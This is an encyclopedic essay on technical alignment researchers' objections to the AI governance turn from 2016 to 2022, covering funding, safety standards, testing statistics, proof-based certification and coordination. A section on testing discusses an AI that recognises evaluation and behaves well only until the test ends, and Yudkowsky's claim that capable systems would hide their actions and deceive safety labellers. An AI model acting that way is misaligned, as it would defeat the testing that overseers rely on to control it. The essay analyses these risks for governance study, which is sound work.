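# Alignment researchers' objections to the turn toward AI governance, 2016–2022

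## Alignment researchers and the rise of AI governance, 2016–2022

Between 2016 and 2022, many people who feared that artificial intelligence could cause a global catastrophe began working on laws, institutions and international agreements. Most of them had first seen the danger as the technical problem of building a very capable machine that does what its makers want, before somebody builds one that does not. The new work brought in political scientists, lawyers and former officials, and within a few years it had research centres, career guides and tens of millions of dollars in funding. Some technical researchers objected to this governance turn. They doubted that rules or agreements could do much so early, and some expected harm.

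### Four terms

AI alignment is the technical problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. In *AI Governance* (2018), the political scientist Allan Dafoe gives a small example of failure, a boat-racing program that learned to collect reward by driving in circles.

AI governance covers the laws, institutions, company commitments, norms and agreements that shape how people build and use AI, and the study of all these. It is broader than regulation: a law that makes a developer test a model before release is governance, and so is a company's own promise to run the test. Dafoe (2019), in *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, included norms and policies alongside institutions and laws, and Muehlhauser, in *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*, specified that he meant institutions in general, "not just governments". So an argument that parliaments will regulate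 AI badly, even if it is right, doesn't apply to much of AI governance.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. A single system that could draft a contract, debug a program and plan a chemistry experiment as well as professionals do would be a candidate. The threshold varied slightly between writers; in 2017, 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, set it at "most or all of the tasks humans could do". Superintelligence is an AI far more capable than people in nearly every field, such as one that could outperform the best scientists, generals and negotiators at their own work.

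Writers of the period often said "AI safety" where others would say "alignment". Dafoe used "safety" for the whole technical side, and granted that safety and governance could together cover all the work needed for beneficial AI.

### The governance turn

The group that did most to define the new field formed at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In July 2017 Dafoe, then an assistant professor at Yale, received two gifts worth $299,320 for research on the global politics of advanced AI. The money covered, among other things, two research assistants and a year spent partly in Oxford, according to Good Ventures' *Yale University — Research on the Global Politics of AI*. Dafoe wrote in *GovAI Annual Report 2018* that by the end of that year his group had a new name, the Center for the Governance of AI, and a core of five full-time researchers. (In 80,000 Hours' interview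 *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, he spoke of "almost a dozen of us", which probably counts affiliates.) The abstract for a $276,000 grant to the programme, on the Future of Life Institute's *Governance of AI Programme* page, stated that developing AGI safely would "require institutions that do not yet exist".

Dafoe dated the first draft of his research agenda to July 2017 and version 1.0 to 27 August 2018. He sorted the field's questions into three clusters. The first, the technical landscape, covered what AI can do, how fast it improves, and how hard it is to make safe. The second was politics among firms, governments and publics, and the third was the arrangements people would ideally create to manage the transition to advanced AI. Only one of the four sources of catastrophe he listed was a failure of alignment. The others were a dictatorship that AI makes unshakeable, a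 war between great powers, and a slow erosion of values under competition, in which each actor gives up more of what it cares about to keep up with its rivals. In his account, even alignment failure was partly political, because safety measures take time and resources, and a developer in a race is short of both.

The agenda comes closest to the objectors' concerns where Dafoe discusses how much safety would cost. On the easy view, developers can prevent catastrophe by spending an extra 1 to 10 percent of the system's development cost. On the middle view, the figure is 10 to 100 percent, and much depends on whether incentives push firms to pay it. On the hard view, it exceeds 100 percent, and Dafoe used a comparison from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best known of the later objectors, who likened the task to building a rocket for a moon landing without ever having done a test launch. Dafoe reasoned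 that the steeper the trade-off between safety and performance, the harder the governance problem and the more extreme the remedies it may require. A technical pessimist who accepted this framework would conclude that governance was badly needed but unlikely to work, and several of the objectors came to roughly that conclusion.

80,000 Hours published *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, a career guide by Miles Brundage, a researcher at the Oxford institute. Wiblin (2017), in *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists*, described it on 6 June 2017 as recently launched. Brundage wrote that policy was "just as important" as technical safety research and had become relatively more neglected. He estimated that less than 10 percent of existing work on AI policy dealt with highly capable future systems, with the rest about topics such as driverless cars and drones.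 He wanted people to start soon because solutions take a long time to put in place, views and interests are less fixed while the technology is young, and nobody could rule out sudden advances.

Advocates of AI governance thought technical work alone would not address how the people holding the technology would behave. Brundage wrote that mishandling arms races, the sharing of benefits or the openness of research "could lead to disaster, even if we can solve the technical challenges". Dafoe went further and called the right institutions "plausibly close to a necessary and sufficient condition" for dealing with the risks.

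They openly acknowledged that they had little to offer so far. Brundage steered people toward research rather than advocacy for the time being, since there were few good proposals to advocate. Carrick Flynn, who also contributed to Dafoe's agenda, argued in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* that much concrete policy work was "necessarily on hold" until researchers had cleared up more basic strategic questions. He advised most newcomers to build up their abilities, get into an influential position and wait for clearer directions. A later guide, 80,000 Hours' *The case for building expertise to work on US AI policy*, recommended that "a significant number of people" prepare for American policy work.

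Much of the money came from Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving. In May 2017 it recommended $1,536,222 for a fellowship, research and meetings at UCLA's law school, according to its *UCLA School of Law — AI Governance*. In January 2019 it granted $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University led by Jason Matheny, former head of the US intelligence community's research agency. Two more grants in 2021, of $8 million and $38.92 million, brought CSET's total to about $102 million.

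Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* lists, among the risks of funding CSET, that the center might draw regulators' attention too soon. The funder worried that regulation "could be premature and might be harmful at this time". In late 2020 Luke Muehlhauser, who had investigated the grant, still could not say whether tighter rules in the United States and Europe would lower the risk of catastrophe or raise it, for example by favouring developers in states with lower safety standards. He called this doubt about whether reaching a goal would do good or harm "sign uncertainty", and gave it as a reason for leaving many goals unfunded.

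The companies also hired. On 3 October 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, announced a unit for ethics and society. In *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society*, Legassick and Harding (2017) wrote that technologists must take responsibility for the social effects of their work. By April 2018 Jack Clark was directing strategy and communications at OpenAI, with a focus on AI policy, according to a biography posted by the U.S. House of Representatives (2018). He later became OpenAI's policy director and then co-founded a rival company, Anthropic, according to CSET's profile *Jack Clark*. Brundage's guide recommended only jobs in policy, safety and security at OpenAI, and only jobs in those areas and ethics at DeepMind.

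### The objectors

Very few people worked on technical AI safety. *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation*, a career profile that argued for more policy work, gave a guess of "20–50 full-time researchers". Dafoe's agenda listed their main workplaces in 2018 as DeepMind, OpenAI, Google Brain, the Future of Humanity Institute, and two organisations in Berkeley, California.

One of the two was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that had studied alignment since before the subject drew much interest. Yudkowsky co-founded it, and Nate Soares ran it for most of these years. They were the most outspoken of the pessimists. Their early doubts are worth following closely because by the end of 2024 MIRI was calling for governments to suspend frontier AI research, in a statement quoted in *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance*.

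The other was the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell leads at the University of California. On 29 August 2016 it announced its founding grant of $5,555,550 over five years. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) describes the grant's purpose as helping to establish AI safety research as a field. CSET's first grant, also from Open Philanthropy and also over five years, was ten times as large. These two grants don't show the total budgets of the two fields, but they give some idea of how the governance turn could look to a technical researcher.

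Alignment researchers also worked inside the companies and in a few very small nonprofits. Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI, then left to found a nonprofit. Redwood Research, which started in 2021, had fewer than ten technical staff in its first months.

Alignment researchers did not form a bloc on governance. Nobody could infer a researcher's view of it from their employer, and Russell spent part of the period campaigning for a treaty against lethal autonomous weapons. A later LessWrong essay, *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, divides people worried about AI into "Poets", represented by Yudkowsky, and "Prosers", represented by Christiano. (The second label comes from "prosaic alignment", the attempt to align systems built with roughly existing methods.) The division concerns how AI will develop and how hard it will be to align, and it does not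 line up neatly with opinions about policy. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) disagreed with Yudkowsky on many technical points but agreed that, even if everyone came to accept the risk, the world might well "respond in a totally unproductive way".

Christiano also thought of alignment as one part of the danger. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he put the risk from alignment failure at around 10 percent and added that this figure left out most of what people normally worry about with AI. Someone who believes that has good reason to want other people working on the other risks. Andrew Critch, an alignment researcher at Russell's centre, argued to Yudkowsky that pessimism about coordination can be self-fulfilling, because people who think it impossible will not try. Yudkowsky passed the warning on to his readers and granted that some leaders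 at DeepMind and Anthropic would probably rather coordinate than destroy the world.

Governance researchers also engaged with alignment researchers. In his acknowledgements, Dafoe thanks Yudkowsky and Soares for comments, conversations or related work, along with Jan Leike, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who were technical safety researchers at companies. This doesn't mean they endorsed his work, but it does show that the two groups were talking in 2018 and that governance researchers knew of the people who doubted them.

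The doubts came down to four objections:

1. Nobody yet knew what a safe AGI would look like, so there was no safety standard precise enough for a regulator to enforce.
2. Companies and states would not jointly hold back from building dangerous AI in the time available.
3. Early regulation, or a campaign to alarm the public, would probably backfire.
4. Policy careers would take talented people away from a research field that had only a few dozen of them.

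Few people held all four objections equally strongly, and at least one had sympathisers on the governance side, as the funder's worry about premature regulation shows.

### The written record

The objectors made their case mostly in forum posts, comment threads, talks and chat logs, often in the middle of a discussion about something else, and seldom in formal papers. One of the more useful texts is a chat that Yudkowsky held with invited guests in early September 2021, in which he gave his views on coordination and public fear under his own name. MIRI published the transcript with light edits and some redactions. Every other speaker appears as "Anonymous", and the software hid who had sent each message even from Yudkowsky. He had asked the guests to express only thoughts they actually held, so their challenges are probably sincere, but a reader cannot tell whether a given line came from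 an engineer at a large company or from someone at a nonprofit.

Ngo and Yudkowsky's Discord conversations, which Soares moderated, are better evidence of who thought what because they identify the speakers by name. Christiano, Rohin Shah and Open Philanthropy's Holden Karnofsky joined later. However, the conversations are mainly about technical questions.

Other objections are known mostly from people who were arguing against them. The main example is *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), in which Katja Grace, who runs the research group AI Impacts, answered a long list of objections she had gathered mostly from conversation. She warned that she had only "a one-person window" into a large community. A summary like hers can preserve an argument that nobody else wrote down, but it cannot show how many people believed the argument, how strongly they believed it, or whether they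 would have accepted her wording.

The objections are also hard to date, because many of the fullest statements come from 2021 and 2022. The views they express may already have been common in Berkeley in 2016, or they may have been responses to later events, such as OpenAI's 2020 release of the language model GPT-3, which persuaded many researchers that they had less time than they had thought.

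## The objection that there was no safety standard to enforce

The objectors said that nobody knew how to write an enforceable safety standard for AGI. A safety standard for AI would have to be precise enough for an outsider to check whether a system or its developer meets it. A law about car headlights works because an inspector can switch them on and look, and a second inspector or the driver would almost always reach the same verdict.

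The objectors argued that a government can enforce a rule only if somebody can tell when a developer has broken it. Enforcing a rule that AI must be safe would therefore require a test that separates safe systems from unsafe ones. Between 2016 and 2022, nobody had such a test for very capable AI, or even an agreed account of what it should measure. If a law had required safety, either developers could have called any system safe and no official could have shown otherwise, or officials would have enforced something else that they could measure.

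Enforcing the wrong standard can do more damage than enforcing none. Stuart Russell described how this happens in an interview with the Carnegie Council (2020), though he was discussing how engineers train image-recognition software, not law. Engineers usually told the software to make as few mistakes as possible, which treats all mistakes as equally bad. Google's software then labelled a person as a gorilla, a far worse error than confusing two breeds of terrier. People use about 20,000 visual categories, so there are some 400 million ways to mistake one for another, and nobody has written down how bad each would be. A regulator who capped the overall error rate at 1 percent would repeat the engineers' mistake, because a system could meet the cap while making the errors people most wanted to prevent.

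### Russell's position on regulation

Russell (2019) states the premise most clearly in *Human Compatible*, his book on how to keep control of machines more capable than people. He wrote that there were "no implementable recommendations" to give governments on that subject. In his view, a regulation such as "AI systems must be safe and controllable" would carry no weight, because the terms had no precise meanings yet and because engineers had no widely known method for making a system safe or controllable. Such a regulation would need both a definition and a method, since inspectors could not check compliance without the first and developers could not comply without the second.

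Despite that passage, Russell did not oppose governance. In the same chapter he pointed to progress "around the edges", including European rules on explaining automated decisions and a California law against AI systems that pose as people in certain circumstances, and he thought both had some bearing on control. His own approach to AI was to build machines that are uncertain about what people want, and that therefore ask permission and let people switch them off. He imagined a time a few years later when researchers had shown, in mathematics and in working products, that this approach succeeded. He suggested that regulators could then specify design templates that software must follow before anyone sells it or connects it to the internet, much as Apple tests programs before it lets them into its App Store. Companies could propose further templates if they supplied proofs that these met the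 requirements, which by then would be well defined.

He still wanted governments to act before then. On the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), he proposed starting with some common-sense rules, such as a general ban on AI systems impersonating humans and a requirement that a person take part in any decision with serious legal effects. He also expected that developers would one day have to pass safety checks before putting an AI system on the internet, but admitted, "I don't know yet what that regulation should say". He wanted to begin early partly to get people used to the idea of regulating software at all. He wrote in the book that the industry had no existing rules, and he hoped it would not take a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl to overcome its resistance to regulation.

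Russell's proposals grew more specific over time. CHAI's *Stuart Russell Speaks at Governance Of and By Digital Technology Conference* (2020) summarises a November 2020 keynote in which he called for basic rights to mental security. In a later interview, The Trajectory's *Stuart Russell*, he argued for red lines that governments can enforce. He agreed with the objectors that nobody could yet write the central rule, but he thought there were other useful rules to write.

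### What 3,000 clean tests would prove

Perhaps a regulator could test a system without defining safety. Suppose the regulator sets 3,000 tasks in which the system could do serious harm, and grants a licence if the system does none. An outsider could check whether a developer had met this requirement, and elementary statistics gives it a definite meaning.

If the system has a chance p of failing in each trial and the trials are independent, the chance that it gets through all 3,000 without a failure is (1 − p)^3000. When p is 0.1 percent, this is about 5 percent. A system with a failure rate of 0.1 percent or higher would therefore pass every trial at most about one time in twenty, so if there are no failures, the regulator can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is lower than 0.1 percent. More generally, after n independent trials with no failures, the 95 percent upper limit on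 the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

If people use a system a million times, a failure rate just below the 0.1 percent limit still allows nearly a thousand failures. Critch calculated in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020) that to be even 55 percent sure that a million operations will all be safe, one must be at least 99.99994 percent sure of each. Reaching that figure by the rule of three would take about 5 million trials without a failure.

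Engineers do meet such demands. Russell told the Carnegie Council that a taxi driver who works eight hours a day for ten years drives for roughly 100 million seconds, and that a competent one makes no serious mistake in that time, though any second could bring one. Engineers call this "eight nines" of reliability, or 99.999999 percent. A driver with six nines would make a fatal mistake about once a month. If each second counts as a trial, establishing eight nines takes 300 million seconds of faultless driving, which is 28 years for one car on the taxi driver's schedule but under two weeks for a fleet of a thousand. A rich company can afford to run that many trials.

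Spending more money does not make the formula's assumptions true, and one of them is that the trials are independent. If the 3,000 tasks are 30 situations, each with a hundred trivial changes of wording, they may provide little more evidence than 30 trials, which would put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 10 percent.

The formula also assumes that the system will meet the same mix of conditions in use as in testing. Critch asked how anyone could know that an operation is safe to perform a million times if it was safe the first thousand times in a controlled setting, but the setting keeps changing. Suppose that 5 percent of real uses are unlike anything in the tests, and that the system fails in a fifth of those. Its overall failure rate is then at least 1 percent, ten times the regulator's calculated limit, even though the system passed every test and the arithmetic was correct.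 More tests of the same sort would lower the calculated limit without changing the real rate.

Self-driving cars had this problem in 2020. Russell said the best of them were approaching the required reliability, but only in good weather, in daylight and on well-marked roads. He recommended limiting where and when people could use them. This is sensible for cars but harder to apply to AGI, because the appeal of a general system is that people can give it tasks nobody listed beforehand.

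Finally, the formula assumes that the system behaves the same way in the test as it would anywhere else. If the system can tell that it is being tested, and has a reason to behave well until the test is over, it may never fail during testing, however often it fails afterwards. In that case, three thousand clean trials, or even three billion, put no upper limit on its failure rate after testing.

In the September 2021 chat, Yudkowsky argued that developers can train an AI not to manipulate people only while people can still spot the manipulation, and he doubted that the training would hold once the system was much more capable. He compared it to teaching a young AI that 2 + 2 = 5 in certain special contexts. As the AI grew more powerful, its general understanding of arithmetic would probably override the exception. He expected a very capable system to hide what it was doing, because hiding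 would be useful for almost any goal. He thought it could also deceive the people labeling its answers safe or unsafe, which would leave a regulator unable even to count its failures.

One of the anonymous guests thought this unlikely, arguing that designers would see signs of the fault in weaker systems and that a system useful for complex work would need deeper safeguards than a patch. Neither of them could settle the matter in 2021, because they were predicting the behaviour of machines that did not exist. A regulator who planned to rely on testing would therefore have had to assume that the guest was right.

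### Proof as an alternative to testing

A mathematical proof avoids the problem of relying on samples because it covers every case. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher and the only guest in the chat who let MIRI use his name, proposed a standard based on proof. Developers would define limits on a system's behaviour, prove that the system stays within them, and run it only on hardware that checks the proof first. A developer might, for example, prove that a robot butler will never leave its owner's premises. Governments could eventually make such hardware compulsory. Checking a proof takes little computation, and Omohundro cited a 500-line program that rapidly checks about 38,000 theorems.

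Yudkowsky replied, "What kind of theorem? What the heck would it say?" Modern AI systems consist largely of enormous arrays of numbers that nobody knows how to read. One can prove that the arithmetic on those numbers stays within certain error margins, but the danger never came from arithmetic errors. A useful theorem would have to mention harm to people, and nobody knew how to express that in terms of the numbers. Omohundro responded that engineers routinely formalise physical facts such as a robot's location, but conceded that he did not know how to constrain a system's use of language.

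They disagreed about what to prove, so faster theorem-proving would not resolve the disagreement. The disagreement also bears on Russell's templates, which were to come with proofs. Russell had said that the requirements must be well defined first, and Yudkowsky thought researchers were nowhere near defining them for the kind of systems companies were building.

### "What's that delay for?"

Yudkowsky also had a version of the objection that applies even when a rule is easy to write and everyone obeys it. When a guest asked whether it would be hopeless to stir up enough public fear to make all AI projects difficult, he asked whether this would gain three months of delay or two years, and then, "What's that delay for, if we all die at the end?"

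On this view, delay is valuable only for the alignment research done during it. As a rough model, suppose researchers have a probability r of solving alignment in any year that it remains unsolved. A delay of D years then adds at most about r × D to the chance that they finish in time. If r is 5 percent, a two-year delay adds at most about 10 percentage points, which would be worth a great deal of political effort. If r is 0.1 percent, the same delay adds at most about 0.2 points. Two people who agree completely about what a law would do can therefore disagree about whether to pass it because they assume different values of r.

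Yudkowsky thought most alignment research was predictably useless for superintelligence, and he made exceptions for only a handful of people. When a guest asked how he would redirect the field if he were its dictator, the first reply that came to mind was "I don't know." He didn't expect more funding to help much, because he thought it mostly produced more low-quality work. Another guest objected that people solve big problems by solving many small ones. Yudkowsky didn't deny this, but he suspected that the guest expected more time and an easier problem than he did.

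He still valued extra time, however. He described the years remaining before AGI as a common resource that researchers use up by publishing their results, and he wished that DeepMind would let its staff keep discoveries secret without losing pay or promotion. He also thought that if the world was going to end, it was better for it to end a year later. He objected to treating delay as a plan. He said of his own suggestions for slowing things down, "None of that saves us without technical alignment progress."

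This is a claim that governance is not enough by itself, and few people in governance had said that it was. Brundage and Dafoe both wanted technical research to continue. The claim becomes an objection to governance only with a further premise, either that the delay has a downside or that the people who obtain it could have raised r by doing research. Yudkowsky did think that a frightened public might shut down the project that could use a breakthrough, but that concerns the side effects of alarm and wouldn't apply to a computer security rule adopted without publicity.

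### Rules that need no theory of safety

The most direct reply was that a rule can be about something other than safety. For example, a rule could require companies to report every training run that uses more than a set amount of computing power. To check compliance, an inspector needs to know which chips a company has and how long they ran, but doesn't need to judge whether the resulting model is safe. The same is true of rules that require developers to publish test results, let outsiders run tests, or protect a model's files against theft. Outsiders have some hope of finding out when a developer breaks any of these rules.

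Some of the measures Yudkowsky himself wanted were of this kind. He wanted research groups to publish less, divide their projects into sealed compartments, and share secrets only with staff who needed them. These are also forms of governance, though he wanted companies to adopt them voluntarily and was wary of inviting more attention from national security officials. Anyone who thinks such measures are worthwhile accepts that institutions can do something useful before anybody can define a safe AGI.

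A 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum took the reply further by describing technical work that makes governance possible, as opposed to technical work on alignment. Engineers might build devices for network switches that recognise large training runs, chips that count their own computations, or software that searches satellite images for secret data centres. The post also argued that a requirement that applied only above a certain scale would be much easier to pass than one that covered everybody who uses a computer.

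The same post described its hardware examples as speculative. Ideally, the devices would be cheap, secure and tamper-proof, and would protect companies' private information. One expert estimated that the equivalent of only 8 to 15 full-time people were working on such things with large-scale risks in mind. So anyone could have written a reporting rule in 2022, but enforcing it against a developer determined to cheat would have required equipment that nobody had built.

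Choosing the threshold was a second difficulty. One of the post's open questions was how much computation should make a training run count as highly risky. An inspector can measure computing power without a theory of safety, but the legislator who sets the threshold has to guess how danger relates to scale. A regulator may therefore enforce the rule perfectly and still be watching the wrong systems. Those who raised the original objection had predicted that officials would fall back on a measurable quantity like this one.

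A commenter on the post cautioned against demanding too much of a measurement, citing the negotiations on the treaty banning nuclear tests. Engineers held out for a monitoring system closer to perfect than the governments politically needed, which slowed the talks and let the treaty's opponents portray its guarantees as too weak. The comparison is limited because test-ban monitors know what they are trying to detect. Still, it suggests that people trained to look for the one case that defeats a system may set a higher standard than an agreement requires.

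The gap between rules and technical methods persisted after 2022. Reuel, Soder and colleagues, in *Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance*, called for targeted research so that governments could put their regulatory proposals into effect, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* set out a research agenda for enforcement and compliance tools. Bucknall (2025), in *An Overview of Technical AI Governance*, gave the example of watermarking, which policymakers had promoted as a way to mark AI output while it was still uncertain how well it worked.

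### Building the institutions and paying for the science

Other replies accepted that the standard was missing but disputed what to do in the meantime. The history Russell cites supports Brundage's point that policy takes a long time to put in place. President Eisenhower proposed an international body for nuclear technology in 1953, and the International Atomic Energy Agency began work in 1957. Many countries and companies have some control over AI, whereas the United States, in Russell's account, had recently had sole control of nuclear technology. If governments wait for researchers to produce a standard before setting up an agency, the standard will go unenforced for several years.

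The history of road safety suggests that lawmakers needn't wait for a safety standard. Russell told the Carnegie Council that death rates were horrifying in the early days of motoring and fell over decades as brakes and training improved and laws about speed and signals accumulated. Nobody had a complete theory of safe driving at the start. But lawmakers could learn from decades of accidents because each one left nearly everyone alive. People who expected the first serious failure of AGI to be the last could not rely on that process. The comparison holds up well for weaker systems, whose mistakes are survivable.

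Governments can also pay for safety research, and the lack of standards looks like a reason to do so. Yudkowsky's doubts about funding apply here, but they concern what researchers had done with it so far. He also said that with ten more people like Paul Christiano "something might go right". By that standard, a grant programme would be worthwhile if it found even a few such people.

Critch drew advice for computer scientists from law's dependence on science. He called the social pressure for AI to have or avoid certain effects a "governance demand". Legislators seldom pass a demand into law unless it looks technically achievable, so when the necessary methods are ten years away, companies can convincingly claim that meeting the demand is impossible. Researchers can remove that excuse by showing that the demand is achievable. Critch thought this was the most important thing a computer scientist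 could do to protect humanity's existence, and he cited existing research on fairness and on interpreting models as examples. He agreed almost entirely with the objectors' premise, but saw it as a reason for technical researchers to think about policy ten to thirty years ahead.

Dafoe wanted a similarly close connection. In his 2022 chapter for *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, he counted research efforts as part of AI governance and argued that the field should be expansive and ambitious. On that definition, working out what a safety standard should require is part of the field's work, so it cannot be a precondition for starting that work.

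Dafoe was one of three critics who discussed *Human Compatible* with Russell, its author, at the 2020 meeting of the American Political Science Association. The others were the Stanford political scientist Rob Reich and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Russell argued there that developers must stop building machines that pursue fixed objectives, and instead build ones that consult people about what they want. A political scientist would naturally ask who will make every developer adopt this change in engineering. Russell had told the Future of Life Institute the year before that ensuring people build and use only the safe kind of system was "a different problem", and that he didn't have a good solution to it.

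### What remains of the objection

Russell's admission counts heavily against the broad version of the objection, that governance should wait until alignment researchers have finished. Even if they succeeded tomorrow, someone would still have to get careless developers to use the result, and the institutions for that would take years to build. Governments could also write useful rules on reporting and security before anyone knows what a safe AGI looks like.

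A narrower version of the objection survives all the replies. Nobody in 2022 could have certified that a system much more capable than its examiners was safe. Testing could not establish this if the system might behave differently under examination, and nobody could state the theorem that a proof of safety would need to prove. Rules about computing power or disclosure don't solve this problem. Even if a government had enforced every rule that the governance researchers proposed, and developers had obeyed them all, the result might still have been a catastrophe.

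Yudkowsky's question about delay also remains open. The answer depends on how fast alignment research can progress, and on that point the replies contained little beyond the hope that more people and more money would help.

The implications of the narrower version depend on who bears the burden of proof. The argument that a safety law would be empty assumes that a developer may go ahead unless an official can show that the system is dangerous. Russell observed that drug regulation instead requires a company to show that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it. If lawmakers put the same burden on AI developers, the lack of any accepted test would make the law a ban, at least on the most capable systems, until somebody devised a test. A pessimist about alignment might welcome that, and Yudkowsky had written fiction about a world that shut down progress in its computing industry and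 made powerful computers only at one hidden base. But he told his guests in 2021 that Earth "was never going to go down that route", for a reason that had to do with coordination.

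## The objection that companies and states could not coordinate in time

Yudkowsky doubted that companies and states could coordinate in time because he expected the number of groups able to build a dangerous AI to keep growing. Even if the leading developers agreed to stop, other groups would catch up within a year or two, and eventually one would go ahead. He had been working out an argument for this pessimism since 2008.

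### One group, a majority or everyone

In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* that laid the groundwork for this objection, Yudkowsky (2008) sorted plans for reducing a risk by how many people have to cooperate. A local strategy needs only one group with enough talent and money to complete a specific task. A majoritarian strategy needs most members of a large body, such as a legislature or the world's governments, to act in a certain way. A unanimous strategy needs everybody to cooperate, so one defector can make it fail.

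He thought local strategies were usually the most practical. Raising a hundred million dollars is hard, but it is far easier than changing politics across the world. Majoritarian strategies sometimes work for people who have decades to build a movement, though he warned that history books mostly leave out the many movements that failed. He considered unanimous strategies impossible. On this scheme, speeding up a desirable technology is a local task, slowing down a dangerous one is a difficult majoritarian task, and stopping a technology altogether tends to require unanimity.

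Whether a majority is enough depends on how much damage one defector can do. Yudkowsky accepted that a law requiring researchers to report their safety plans, or punishing those whose AI causes harm, could work without preventing every mistake, as long as the mistakes were survivable. If a single bad AI can cause a global catastrophe, general compliance doesn't help much. He compared that situation to dealing cards from a deck until the ace of clubs turns up. He also thought that the technology determines how much damage one defector can do, and that people can no more choose the amount than they can choose the speed of light.

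His own plan was local. It required only one group to make the first sufficiently powerful AI safe, and people could then call on that AI to help with whatever came next, so humanity would not need to coordinate. He also thought that if AI improved gradually, without sharp jumps in intelligence, it should be possible to switch to a plan for making most AIs safe, in which laws would have had a real part. He mostly left this qualification out of his later writing.

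### No agreed signal

Even people willing to cooperate need to know when to start. Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay MIRI announced in its *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017), that no event before AGI itself would make everyone agree that the time to act had come.

He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75 percent of the time. When a student sat with two actors who pretended not to care, the figure fell to 10 percent. When three real students sat together, five groups out of eight did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. If each student in a group had been as likely to respond as a student alone, independently of the others, someone would have responded in about 98 percent of groups. Eight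 groups is a small sample, but the gap between 98 percent and three in eight is very large.

In his explanation, each student looked to the others to see whether to be alarmed, and saw people trying to look calm. A fire alarm solves this problem even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke. Everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky expected signs of approaching AGI to resemble the smoke, because people could always argue about what the signs meant.

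Yudkowsky's view had some historical support. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. At a conference where a panel of prominent AI researchers agreed that AGI was far off, Yudkowsky had also asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One predicted that programs scoring 50 to 60 percent on Winograd schemas, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, would not reach 80 or 90 percent. Within months a new result reached about 70 percent, which didn't disprove the prediction but was probably closer to doing so than the panellist had expected.

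The essay was aimed mainly at people who planned to put off alignment research until AGI was closer. Its argument applies at least as well to governments and companies, since a firm that will stop only when its rivals agree on the danger is in much the same position as the students. One commenter on the essay pointed out that people respond to fire alarms partly because they have practised since childhood, and wondered whether a somewhat arbitrary AI milestone could serve as an alarm if people trained themselves to act on it. Developers could similarly agree in advance on a test score or a quantity of computing power that would trigger a stop, and wouldn't need to agree later on what it proved. They would still have to agree on the trigger, and Yudkowsky predicted that any two people who proposed one would propose completely different things.

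The essay also introduced what he called the law of continued failure. If a country is incompetent enough to protect its bank accounts with a nine-digit number, he wrote, it won't become competent when thieves obtain a hundred million of the numbers. In his view, institutions that would respond well to a disaster have mostly been doing well already. He offered this as a rule of thumb and gave no count of how often institutions learn from disasters. Nate Soares later used it in an argument about pandemics.

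### Two years between the leader and the rest

By the September 2021 chat, Yudkowsky no longer expected the local strategy to work either. A guest asked whether his gloom came mainly from technical or social problems. He answered that the problems were technical, because a handful of cooperating projects could do nothing to prevent somebody else from building AGI "3 months or 2 years later". The guest replied that this sounded like a very large coordination problem, since humanity could agree not to build AGI. Yudkowsky said he hadn't been considering a world with "a collective telepathic hivemind", and that relative to any plausible amount of coordination the problem was technical.

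They were both right, since they made different assumptions. Nobody would need to solve alignment if every capable group refrained from building AGI forever, and coordination would be unnecessary if the first group to build AGI could align it and use it to stop the others. Yudkowsky had given up on universal restraint years earlier and now doubted that the first group could succeed in time, which left him without a plan.

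He described how he expected AGI to proliferate, or spread from its first developer to others. DeepMind might build it first. If no foreign government stole the code immediately, another group would build it about a year later, and if that group was Anthropic, he could imagine it also choosing not to push its system to dangerous levels. A year after that, the technology would begin to reach Facebook's AI laboratory, hobbyists, and intelligence agencies that steal code from one another. He imagined Chinese, Russian and French agencies all obtaining a copy, with China and Russia sensibly declining to run it and France passing it to three French companies. Fear of proliferation could also push the first developer to move too fast.

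A guest suggested that nobody wants an unaligned AGI, so developers would stop once they understood the danger. Yudkowsky replied that many would be eager to build one because they expected it to be impressive or profitable and did not expect it to destroy the world. His pessimism therefore depended only on people continuing to disagree about the risk for about two years after AGI became possible, not on developers being malicious.

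In June 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky condensed the argument into the fourth item of "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", his list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. He argued that the graphics processors used to train AI are everywhere, and that researchers keep improving their methods and publishing them. In his view, two years after the leading developer could destroy the world, five others could too, and the share of the world's computing power needed to do so would keep shrinking. If all the major developers refrained from building AGI, they would postpone the deadline for solving alignment, but they would not remove it unless progress in both hardware and software stopped completely worldwide.

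This is especially demanding if the claim about software is right. Suppose governments froze the world's stock of chips, but each year better methods halved the computation needed to train a given system. After five years, a group would need only about 3 percent of the original computation, and many more groups would have that much. Governments that froze only chips would therefore have to monitor smaller and smaller buyers.

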